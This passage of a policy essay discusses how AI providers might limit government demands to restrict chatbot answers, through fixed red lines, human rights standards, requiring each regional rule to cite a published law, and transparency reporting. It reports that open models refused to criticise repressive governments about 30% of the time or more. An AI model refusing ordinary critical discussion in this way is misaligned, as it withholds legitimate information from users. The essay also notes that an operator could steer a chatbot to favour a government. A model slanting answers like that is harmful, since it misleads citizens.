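Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run open models on their own phones, and dissidents could share versions that question their rulers. That would reduce the harm of both withdrawal and compliance. However, people would need to know that such models exist, have a good enough phone and be willing to take the risk. Another problem is that DeepSeek and Llama, which anyone can download, both refused to criticise repressive governments about 30% of the time or more.

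### Fixing what a layer may change

The remaining reply is for providers to limit in advance what any local rule may do, as OpenAI tries to do with its red lines. A provider could allow rules that remove a kind of content and forbid rules that insert false statements, identify critics to the police or change facts. Since no local rule could override these limits, an employee who received a demand for a forbidden rule could refuse it without arguing the case again.

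OpenAI wrote its red lines, can change them, and decides whether a demand crosses one. Deleting criticism of a president in the month before an election seems to count as eroding participation in civic processes, but a company that wanted to stay in the country could call it compliance with a defamation law. Operators have even more freedom, because OpenAI lets developers explicitly steer the model's point of view within its safety boundaries. A state broadcaster with an ordinary API account might therefore not need a special agreement to build a chatbot that favours the government.

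The company would find it harder to bend a standard it didn't write. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, under which laws that penalise criticism of governments are incompatible with the right to free expression. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights as far as they can. By this standard, Germany's law on Holocaust denial and Thailand's law on insulting the king are not equivalent, even though a classifier can enforce either one. But the UN principles aren't binding, and they don't help an employee in Bangkok who faces arrest because the company refused to enforce the Thai law.

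A more modest rule could stop many government demands that lack legal force. The provider could require every entry in its regional rule list to cite a published law or a written order, with an end date. Under this rule, a lawyer would have had to check what legal force India's advisory of March 2024 had, and a telephone call from a minister's office would not have qualified. The rule would not protect against repressive laws that a state has formally adopted, and all five restrictive countries that the Board chose have and enforce such laws.

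Outsiders would also need to see the list, or at least its size. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already reports government requests for user data, with 620 for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies between January and June 2026. A similar count of demands to restrict answers, by country and with the number the company refused, would show whether the demands grow as compliance gets easier. EU law already requires part of this. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that providers there must publish regular reports on their content moderation, including how they responded to government orders.
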